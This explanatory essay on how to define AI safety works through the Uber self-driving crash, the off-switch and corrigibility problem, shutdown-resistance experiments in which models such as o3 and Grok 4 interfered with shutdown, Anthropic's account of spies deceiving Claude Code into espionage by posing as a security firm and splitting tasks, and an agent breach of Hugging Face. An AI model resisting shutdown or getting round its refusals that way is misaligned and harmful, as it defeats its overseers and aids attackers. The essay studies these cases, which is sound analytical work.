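Some people who follow the debate think the crash holds nothing of interest to alignment researchers. They argue that a car's goals are fairly clear and include not hitting things. A car doesn't need to know whether an object is a person, a bicycle or a sofa to avoid it, so one that can't cope with unrecognised objects is simply unsafe. On this view, the remedy is better tracking and better brakes, and questions about human values or self-modifying machines are irrelevant.

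Others see the crash as a small version of the general problem of how software should act when it can't identify an object. A more capable AI system would face the same problem with more at stake. Roads are full of strange objects, and no set of training examples includes all of them. A car has to predict where an object will go before it enters the lane, even if the software has mislabeled it or a reflection has confused the sensors. Braking for everything unfamiliar would make the car very slow and could be dangerous. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking.

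The record supports parts of both views. The changing labels were evidence that the software's classification was uncertain, but the planning software treated each label as correct. In that sense, the system was overconfident. It is less clear that Herzberg was unlike the examples in its training, because the NTSB's account does not establish which examples Uber had used, and a pedestrian with a bicycle is not an unusual sight.

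The faults behind this crash were simple to fix once they were known. Uber simulated the same events with its revised software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But simulating a known crash is a weak test of how the software would handle an unfamiliar object. Ordinary engineering would have saved Herzberg, as its advocates say, but those who see a wider problem are right that a list of past failures will always be incomplete.

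Neither view includes much about Uber as an organisation. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared real failures with the categories that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. They put the Uber crash under safe exploration, the problem of preventing harm while a system learns. Uber was collecting data on public roads with a car that it expected to make mistakes, so they think the important question is what protected other people from those mistakes.

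The category fits only loosely. The cleaning robot in the 2016 paper explores by trying new actions, but Uber's car was not doing that when it hit Herzberg. Engineers gathered recordings and used them to improve the software later. Raji and Dobbe's broader point is still persuasive, because a researcher who studied only the learning algorithm would miss the empty passenger seat and the unwatched videos.

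They go too far, however, in concluding that people's neglect of the safety features mattered and the way the features worked did not. Limiting the software's emergency braking and disabling Volvo's system were technical decisions, and the NTSB found that both had increased the risk. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) later made a similar criticism of the *International AI Safety Report*.

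### Standards for a car that works as designed

Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The delay lasted exactly one second, and the brakes stayed within their limits. Much of the harm came from software that did what its designers intended, so the crash is hard to address under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions.

The 2022 standard ISO 21448 addresses this kind of problem. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that it covers two kinds of insufficiency. A specification can be incomplete, as Uber's was when it left out people who cross away from a crosswalk, or the technology can perform too poorly, as Uber's classifier did. Either can stay harmless until a triggering condition exposes it, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

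Engineers who follow ISO 21448 search for hazardous situations they don't yet know about until they judge the remaining risk reasonable. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is always possible before a car goes on sale, because there may be very many hazards that are each very rare.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 10,000 such hazards and that a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average. It will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. A company that tests for a million miles will see about 100 hazards, nearly all different. If it fixes every hazard it saw, about 9,900 remain, and the rate of dangerous events falls by only about 1%.

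UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, makes more allowance for this. A company has to write a safety case for the whole vehicle, then collect evidence from the road and keep correcting the design. It also counts damage to property and the environment as losses, while ISO 26262 counts only injury to people. But UL 4600 would not have fully solved the problem in Tempe. It was still awaiting approval when the NTSB finished its investigation in 2019, and the NTSB did not expect it to give comprehensive guidance on testing unfinished systems.

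### What the human driver used to do

Koopman and Widen argue that older definitions of safety rely on a human driver, an assumption engineers rarely had to state. ISO 26262, for example, rates whether a driver could still avoid harm after a malfunction, which is hard to apply to a car with nobody in it. Safety cases traditionally cover a particular environment, such as dry roads in daylight, and rely on a person to notice when conditions have changed. A driverless car has to detect for itself that it has left the conditions it was designed for. This is particularly hard for a learned system, which may have no way to represent a feature that its training data lacked.

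Drivers also deal with other people's emergencies and with the law. By 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis, or driverless taxis, interfered with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured a person, and many involved no collision. A robotaxi that stops because its software can't handle a situation avoids a crash but may block a fire engine.

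In a more serious case that year, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. After stopping, it lost track of the person underneath and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian. Pulling over is normally a sensible precaution, but a human driver who had just hit someone would be expected to find out where that person was before moving the car.

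Another robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. As in Tempe, the car's software discarded information it needed. The sensors had detected both halves of the bus, but the software tracked the front half and ignored the rear.

US regulators can act on a pattern of harm even when they can't reproduce a particular defect. NHTSA investigated collisions between emergency vehicles and Tesla cars with driving automation switched on, eventually covering at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. Koopman and Widen report that the recall that followed in 2023 addressed a problem common to those crashes, which was that the system could operate in unsuitable conditions with an inattentive driver. Another recall involved software that worked as specified but broke the law, because it was designed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

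Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is a limit on total risk. Suppose that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians, and that driverless cars would halve total deaths to 50 but double pedestrian deaths to 40. A definition based only on total risk would count this as an improvement, whereas a constraint on harm to pedestrians would rule it out.

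The proposal would catch problems that a count of deaths misses, but it would also greatly broaden the meaning of "safety". Koopman and Widen's examples include robotaxis that draw passengers away from public transport, which is safer than any car. A manufacturer can test whether its car yields to a fire engine, but it has little control over how many people take the bus. Fearnley and Habli warned about this difficulty with testing.

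### How the definitions classify the death, and who was responsible

Herzberg's death falls under the broad definition because an AI system contributed to it. It also falls under the engineering definition. The standards that followed suggest that safety engineering had to be extended to handle systems that learn from data, but that it could still address the fault.

The narrow definition excludes this death because the car did not resist its operator. She could take control by touching the brake or turning the wheel, and her last-moment steering did switch the system off. She lost control only in the sense that she wasn't paying attention. Research on how AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations could still belong to a narrow field if it also applied to more powerful systems.

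The NTSB determines the causes of accidents but not legal liability. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing of the road with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. Raji and Dobbe misreport these findings when they describe Uber's safety culture as the official cause.

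Putting the operator first is defensible because she broke a clear rule and could probably have prevented the crash. But Uber had made her the main defence against its software's mistakes, although research had long shown that people do this job badly. Koopman and Widen borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame when a technical system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

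Uber suspended the operator and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Arizona's governor had suspended the company's permission to test there eight days after the crash, but the state did not change its rules. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, other companies could still test cars in Arizona just as Uber had.

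## The off switch: when a system has a reason to resist being stopped

The operator of Uber's test car could switch off its driving system by touching the brake or turning the wheel. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep even very intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote the talk and ask how hard it would be to turn off a machine that could prevent it. The narrow definition of AI safety depends on the answer, because it concerns systems that can prevent people from stopping them and also have a reason to do so.

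### Why a chess robot might try to stay on

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), from a talk given in 2008, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so any action that allows this scores very badly against its goal. A capable enough robot would therefore act to stay on, although chess is harmless and nobody gave the robot a survival instinct. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that some adults at Omohundro's lectures stood up red in the face to dispute this reasoning, while his nine-year-old nephew followed it easily.

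Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument a more general form, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation is one, because an agent that keeps running can do more to reach its final goal.

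Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file a tax return to save themselves trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. Similarly, an agent has a reason to resist shutdown if resisting would serve its goal better than complying, whether or not the agent feels anything.

He also points out that software can copy itself, so an agent may have little need to preserve any particular copy as long as some system with the same goal keeps running. Such an agent might let people switch off one machine but resist a change to its goals.

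Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument that an agent has a reason to resist being stopped considers one goal at a time, although an agent may have several. Suppose a robot gives a value of 10 to fetching coffee and 50 to obeying a request to stop. Staying on helps it fetch the coffee, but it still stops when asked because it values obeying more. Thorstad adds that an argument about existential risk must also show that the agent would resist even when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Many goals would be much harder to achieve after a catastrophe, so they would give the agent a reason to stop.

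In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis on imagined agents with randomly selected desires. Even these agents were biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they already had. This partly supports the thesis, but a bias among agents with random desires does not show what any particular agent will do.

Omohundro's wording is consistent with Thorstad's robot, since a strong preference for obeying people would counteract the tendency to resist being stopped. The two writers disagree mainly about how hard it is to give an agent a preference that strong.

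### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four requirements for a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction:

1. It lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

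Programmers can easily make a simple program stop at the press of a button. This is harder with an agent capable enough to consider ways of keeping anyone from pressing it. One remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but Soares and colleagues proved that this creates a new problem if the reward is the wrong size.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's ordinary work is worth 100 to it if nobody presses the button, and that someone presses it half the time. The agent can give up 5 units of that work to either reduce the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

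| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 89.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 160 | 130 | 101.5 | 153.5 |

The agent does best by preventing the button from being pressed if the reward for shutting down is 40, and by getting it pressed if the reward is 160, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers. It leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on, because it is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

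Indifference is fragile, because the designers have to match the two values in every situation. An agent that does not care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to repair it, and repairing it is the third requirement. Soares and colleagues did not know of a solution that met all their requirements. They also rejected simply penalising deception, because the agent would then have a reason to look for forms of deception the penalty did not cover.

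### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know *U* exactly. It has three options:

1. It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
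3. It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

If the person knows *U* and chooses correctly, waiting yields *U* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the best it could do alone, is

gain = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible, weighted by probability.

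Suppose the robot thinks that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The gain is 6 − 0 = 6, so the robot waits. If the person always chooses correctly, the gain is never negative, because the person blocks only harmful actions. It is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

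The result depends on the robot treating the person's choice as evidence about *U*. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, the choice would carry no information about *U*. Waiting would then yield half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the robot is certain that *U* is +10, but the person wrongly stops it one time in ten. Waiting yields 0.9 × 10 = 9 and acting yields 10, so the robot bypasses the person.

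This isn't always a bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch the car off. The danger is that the calculation comes out the same whether or not the robot's certainty is justified, so a wrongly certain robot would bypass a person who was right to stop it.

The next table extends the example. The action is again worth +10 or −20, and the person makes mistakes equally often in both directions. The last column gives the error rate at which waiting stops being the robot's best option.

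| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 60% confidence, the robot should defer to someone who is wrong 40% of the time. At 99% confidence, it should bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 2% of the time, which probably includes most people in an emergency.

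Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution, or bell curve:

gain = (variance × responsiveness) − (|average *U*| × chance of being overruled)

Variance measures the robot's uncertainty, and responsiveness measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. More uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait, as long as the person's choices depend on the action's value.

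Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which actions were worth proposing. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened its reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

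Thorstad describes a similar drawback in work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an agent has no reason to avoid shutdown, but it also passes up useful work. If a short run collected one coin and a long run ten, an agent that chose each equally often would average 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect ten. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown.

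### What the model assumes

The most important assumption in the off-switch game is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. Omohundro's chess robot has the goal of winning at chess, and a person's objection gives it no information about how to do that. The game therefore describes a design that might work, but designers would still have to build a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the person.

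Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and assume they can correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might experiment to find out which drugs satisfy people most, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. It would be unsure which drug was best but certain of the rule it used to judge them, and the programmers got that rule wrong.

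The game also happens only once, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Even without such a plan, a robot can have less reason to wait as it learns more about people, because it becomes more confident and moves down the table.

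A further assumption is that the robot's beliefs are well founded. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model as a game in which Nature picks the value of the action from a known probability distribution, but nobody has such a distribution for everything a general-purpose agent might do.

More recent theorems give less reason for optimism, and Thorstad disputes two of them. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when he tells it to. An urgent request to shut down is also evidence that should lead an agent to take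 more seriously the possibility that continuing would be disastrous.

This repeats the lesson of the off-switch game and has the same weakness. The request changes the agent's decision only if the agent cares about what people want or about the disaster they fear. Thorstad thinks those who predict catastrophe should have to show that agents won't care. He is right that the theorem doesn't show this, but a developer who plans to release an agent would presumably want evidence that the agent will care.

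A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar concerns situations that an agent never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In a new situation with many alternatives to shutting down, most of those goals favour one alternative or another. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will apply that lesson to an unattended albino snake too. Current models carry lessons over to new situations, though imperfectly, so the theorem probably overstates the danger.

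### The abilities a system would need

A reason to resist matters little if a system can't act on it. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) limits its argument to systems with three properties, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out in full:

1. Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
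2. Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using models of the world.
3. Strategic awareness: those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

The car door's controller and MCAS have none of these properties, since both simply follow fixed rules.

Uber's car comes closer, because its software predicted where objects would go and chose a path around them. Whether this limited planning meets the second condition depends on how strictly one reads the condition. The car clearly fails the other two, because it drove worse than an attentive person and predicted how road users would move but not what its operator or Uber might do to it.

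Carlsmith's three conditions describe only a system's abilities. A system could meet all three and still accept correction, as the robot in the off-switch game does when it is uncertain enough about what the human wants. A precise version of the narrow definition therefore covers systems that can, or may soon be able to, prevent people from stopping them, and whose goals could be better served by doing so.

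### The shutdown tests of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to test whether existing models resist shutdown. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, the company's Claude 4 model acted against a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. The largest study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models. The models had to solve a series of simple maths problems, and partway through they were told that asking for the next one would shut them down.

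According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that an order to allow shutdown was less effective in the system prompt than in the user's message. It would be expected to work better there, because a system prompt is a standing instruction from the developer that normally outranks the user's messages. In some versions of the test, a model interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

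A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. In a similar test, the team told three models which order took priority and exactly how to comply. All resistance disappeared, even when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced. The models also complied every time the shutdown came after the task was finished, although a model that valued its own survival would have had just as much to lose then.

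These results are good evidence against a strong survival drive in the models tested. They are weaker evidence about Grok 4, the most resistant model in the larger study, because the DeepMind team did not test it. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper also attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, so the two groups disagree less about the cause than the debate might suggest.

These results are consistent with Omohundro's argument. His chess robot has no survival drive either, and resists only because it would have to stop playing chess. A model that resists in order to finish its maths problems is a small-scale example of the same thing. Thorstad's reply also fits the results, since a clear instruction with a higher priority usually outweighed the task. It is still disputed whether clear instructions will be enough for more capable agents on longer tasks, where developers can't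 foresee every conflict.

Thorstad lists further reasons for caution: the study used a single task, no one could have come to harm, and most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from Grok 4. He is right that the results are far from evidence of a coming catastrophe, but they are poor by the standards of safety engineering. An emergency stop on a factory machine would be unacceptable if it failed one time in 50, or worked only when the operator phrased the request carefully.

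*The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least common motives for misaligned behaviour, at roughly 16%. That rate is not negligible, but it is well below the rates in scenarios that researchers designed to put models under pressure.

Neither ambiguous instructions nor unfinished tasks explain one finding very well. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California tests in which models acted to preserve other models, which the researchers call peer preservation. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty in their training data, or that they might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Imitation seems the simpler explanation, since people have written a great deal about protecting one another. If it is correct, a model can resist a shutdown without the reasoning that Omohundro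 and Bostrom describe.

For the people who have to stop a system, its motive may matter less than where the off switch is. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output takes effect only when another program carries it out. Engineers can therefore put the switch in that program or in the power supply, where it doesn't depend on the model, much as the cutout switches on the 737 MAX didn't depend on MCAS. Unlike MCAS, however, an agent that can write and run code may be able to reach the program that contains its switch.

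## The 2025 AI espionage campaign: misuse carried out mostly by a machine

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that spies were using its Claude models to break into the computers of companies and governments. Anthropic closed the spies' accounts and did not report that the model resisted. The spies had chosen the harmful goal, but Claude did most of the work towards it. The campaign is therefore a test case for the second of the five questions, whether human intent determines how to classify a harm.

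### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group succeeded in a handful of cases.

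The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. They built software around it that divided each operation into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and used the results to set the next tasks. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In a summary of the report, Anthropic estimated that each operation needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

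In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on the operation. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching a victim's database and sorting the contents, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

Claude often overstated what it had found, and it sometimes produced passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's summary first gave the attack's peak speed as thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

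Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers got around this by deceiving it. They pretended the work was defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless, so Claude never had the whole plan. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

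### Doubts and later evidence

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the limits of the automation in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. People built the framework, which he called the hardest part of the system, and had to review Claude's work before it could go on to the next stage. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, but said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

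Both descriptions can be accurate, because Claude's share of the work depends on whether the total includes building the framework. As an invented example, suppose people spend 200 hours building it, and each operation then takes 100 hours of work, of which Claude does 85.

| Number of operations | Claude's hours | Total hours, including the framework | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 300 | 28% |
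| 30 | 2,550 | 3,200 | 80% |

The attackers have to build the framework only once, so the automation becomes more valuable to them with every target they add.

Several outside experts complained that they could not check Anthropic's claims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attacker. He added that the techniques were all familiar and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated.

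Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was harsher, telling a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" (rules that favour the companies that lobby for them), according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic's commercial interests are a good reason to want independent evidence, but they don't make its account false.

The evidence linking the campaign to China is also partly private. Klein mentioned overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security, and attackers who kept office hours and took weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model, whose developer was likely to catch them, when they had private ones. She suggested that they wanted publicity. *Security researchers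 question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites a New York Times report in which a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking. It also describes independent researchers' finding that AI agents could not yet do multi-step tasks without human input.

Later evidence counts against that last judgement, though it also comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned over one year for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of attackers with medium scores. The paper attributes the difference to the way GTG-1002's framework let Claude link the techniques together. It also reports that people directed the final transfer of data, which supports Klein's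 earlier caution.

Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. Martin wrote in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) that security experts had largely applauded the report, although it did not give overall figures for the misuse Anthropic detects.

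### Unintended harm and deliberate attack

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by intent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

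They explain the difference with a message that might change in transit. Random noise is a safety problem, and the sender can deal with it by adding a check number that the recipient recalculates. In a simple version, the check number is the sum of the digits, so a payment of 120 goes out with the number 3. If noise turns 120 into 170, the digits add up to 8 and the recipient notices the error. But a thief who changes the payment to 900 can also change the check number to 9. To stop the thief, the sender has to calculate the number with a secret key.

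A model's refusals have a similar weakness. Suppose a model wrongly accepts a harmful request one time in 100, at random. A user who makes one such request will probably get a refusal, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A real attacker could do better, because each refusal gives some information about which wording to avoid.

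Lin and colleagues place misuse where safety and security overlap. They note that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* included preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" in its definition of safety. They accept this broad usage for public discussion and high-level policy, but think researchers and funders should keep the two fields distinct because preventing accidents and defending against attackers require different methods and expertise.

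The GTG-1002 campaign is hard to classify as only a security problem or only a safety problem. It is a security problem because the attackers acted on purpose, both when they deceived Claude and when they used it against other organisations. But the refusals they got around were a safety measure. Lin and colleagues list content filters and training with human feedback among the methods of AI safety, and they acknowledge that an attack can defeat such measures. Preventing a repeat requires understanding both how the model learned to refuse and how attackers behave.

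Intent is also harder to assign when a model chooses most of the steps. The attackers wanted their targets' secrets, but Claude often decided where to look and what to try next. Suppose it had accidentally disabled a chemical plant's safety controls while looking for documents, causing an explosion. The attackers would have intended the break-in but not the explosion, so the operation would have included both an attack and an accident. Such cases become more likely as people give agents more freedom, because people then know less about how an agent will carry out an order.

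### Three classifications and their remedies

The GTG-1002 campaign could count as plain misuse, as a failure of Claude's safety training or as a sign of dangerous autonomy. These classifications lead to different remedies.

If the campaign was plain misuse, Claude was a tool, like the ordinary hacking programs it ran. The remedies are then law enforcement and limits on who can use the model. Anthropic tried both by working with the authorities and closing accounts. Neither is very effective against a foreign state, which can protect its spies from arrest and help them open new accounts. Attackers can also steal someone else's access. In 2026 Anthropic described criminals who took a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

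However, Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, whereas a password cracker works for anyone who runs it. On this view the campaign was a safety failure, and the remedy is better refusal training. It is less clear that the failure was misalignment, because Claude did what its users wanted, though not what its developer wanted. Better values might not have prevented it either, since a model with good values can still be deceived into doing harm.

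Refusals are difficult to improve because honest security testers ask for the same kinds of help as attackers. Suppose one in 1,000 of these requests comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 99% of attackers' requests but also 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 honest ones, or about ten honest requests for every malicious one.

This case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often cannot judge harm from a single request. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and Anthropic caught the attackers through their sustained activity. Anthropic has since introduced filters that block clearly prohibited requests. Guru and colleagues also describe a programme that lets verified defenders do work that could also help attackers. Checking who users are counters the false story about a cybersecurity firm more directly than teaching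 Claude to be suspicious would.

People who worry about loss of control may be more concerned that an AI system that nobody controlled could use the skills Claude used for the spies, such as finding its way through an unfamiliar network, to pursue a goal of its own. The remedy would be to limit those skills, for example by not releasing models above a certain level of hacking ability.

The campaign is only partial evidence for this classification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for loss of control, and the campaign is mainly evidence about one of them, capability. The attackers supplied the goal and the opportunity, and they still had to check Claude's results. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which no person ordered, is more relevant to whether a system would use such skills without a malicious user.

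Limiting capability would also take useful skills away from defenders. Anthropic gives this as its reason for continuing to release such models, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the data from this campaign. The company profits from those releases, but attackers and defenders do use some of the same skills, because someone who finds a weakness can either exploit it or repair it. It is less certain that defenders gain as much as attackers. Anthropic itself warned in its September 2026 report that capable attackers may now be able to change their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them.

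The classifications are compatible, and a government or company could reasonably use all three remedies. Human intent largely determines who is to blame for the campaign, but which remedy would prevent the most harm depends on how easily attackers can find another model, how well a developer can recognise attackers, and how much defenders would lose.

### Can a narrow field leave out misuse?

The broad definition includes GTG-1002. The engineering definition includes it only if safety engineering covers security engineering, which has traditionally been a separate discipline. The campaign falls outside a narrow definition that covers only systems that can resist being stopped and have a reason to do so.

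The objection to leaving out misuse is that an obedient system could kill as many people as a rogue one if its user wanted them dead. A shortage of skilled helpers partly limits such users, and Klein estimates that Claude and its framework replaced much of a ten-person team. If AI gave similar help to someone making a biological weapon, more people could become capable of mass murder even if every model did as it was told. Solving the problem of control would not prevent this and could make it worse, since a model that always accepts its user's corrections would also accept a murderer's.

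Supporters of a narrow field can reply that police forces, intelligence agencies and security companies already deal with criminals and hostile states. These institutions have studied human attackers for decades and do not need a new field to understand espionage. Beaumont's criticism supports this reply, because tools that already detect the techniques should work whether a person or a model uses them. The campaign was also far from a catastrophe.

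Existing defences may not remain adequate, though. Murray, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, argued that even people unimpressed by current AI-enabled hacking would be foolish to assume it won't improve. Existing defences are also better suited to dealing with the attackers than with the model. A police force can look for spies, but it cannot retrain Claude, and it may not learn what they asked Claude to do unless Anthropic shares its records. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, said the 2026 cases were known only because Anthropic had investigated them. Martin quotes his warning that companies will stop sharing such findings if nobody encourages or requires them to.

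Preventing misuse therefore requires both people who understand the models and people who understand criminals, whichever field employs them. If AI risk is defined narrowly as loss of control, the field can leave misuse to security specialists, but a narrow definition based on the size of the harm has to include misuse that could kill people on a catastrophic scale.

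## The Hugging Face breach of 2026: rogue agents or failed containment

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, whereas the spies who used Claude in 2025 chose the targets themselves. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) treats the breach as a loss of control. Others see it as a failure of computer security, a series of bad management decisions, or the result of models having the wrong goals. Nearly all of them relied on the same few documents, so they disagree more about how to classify the breach than about what happened.

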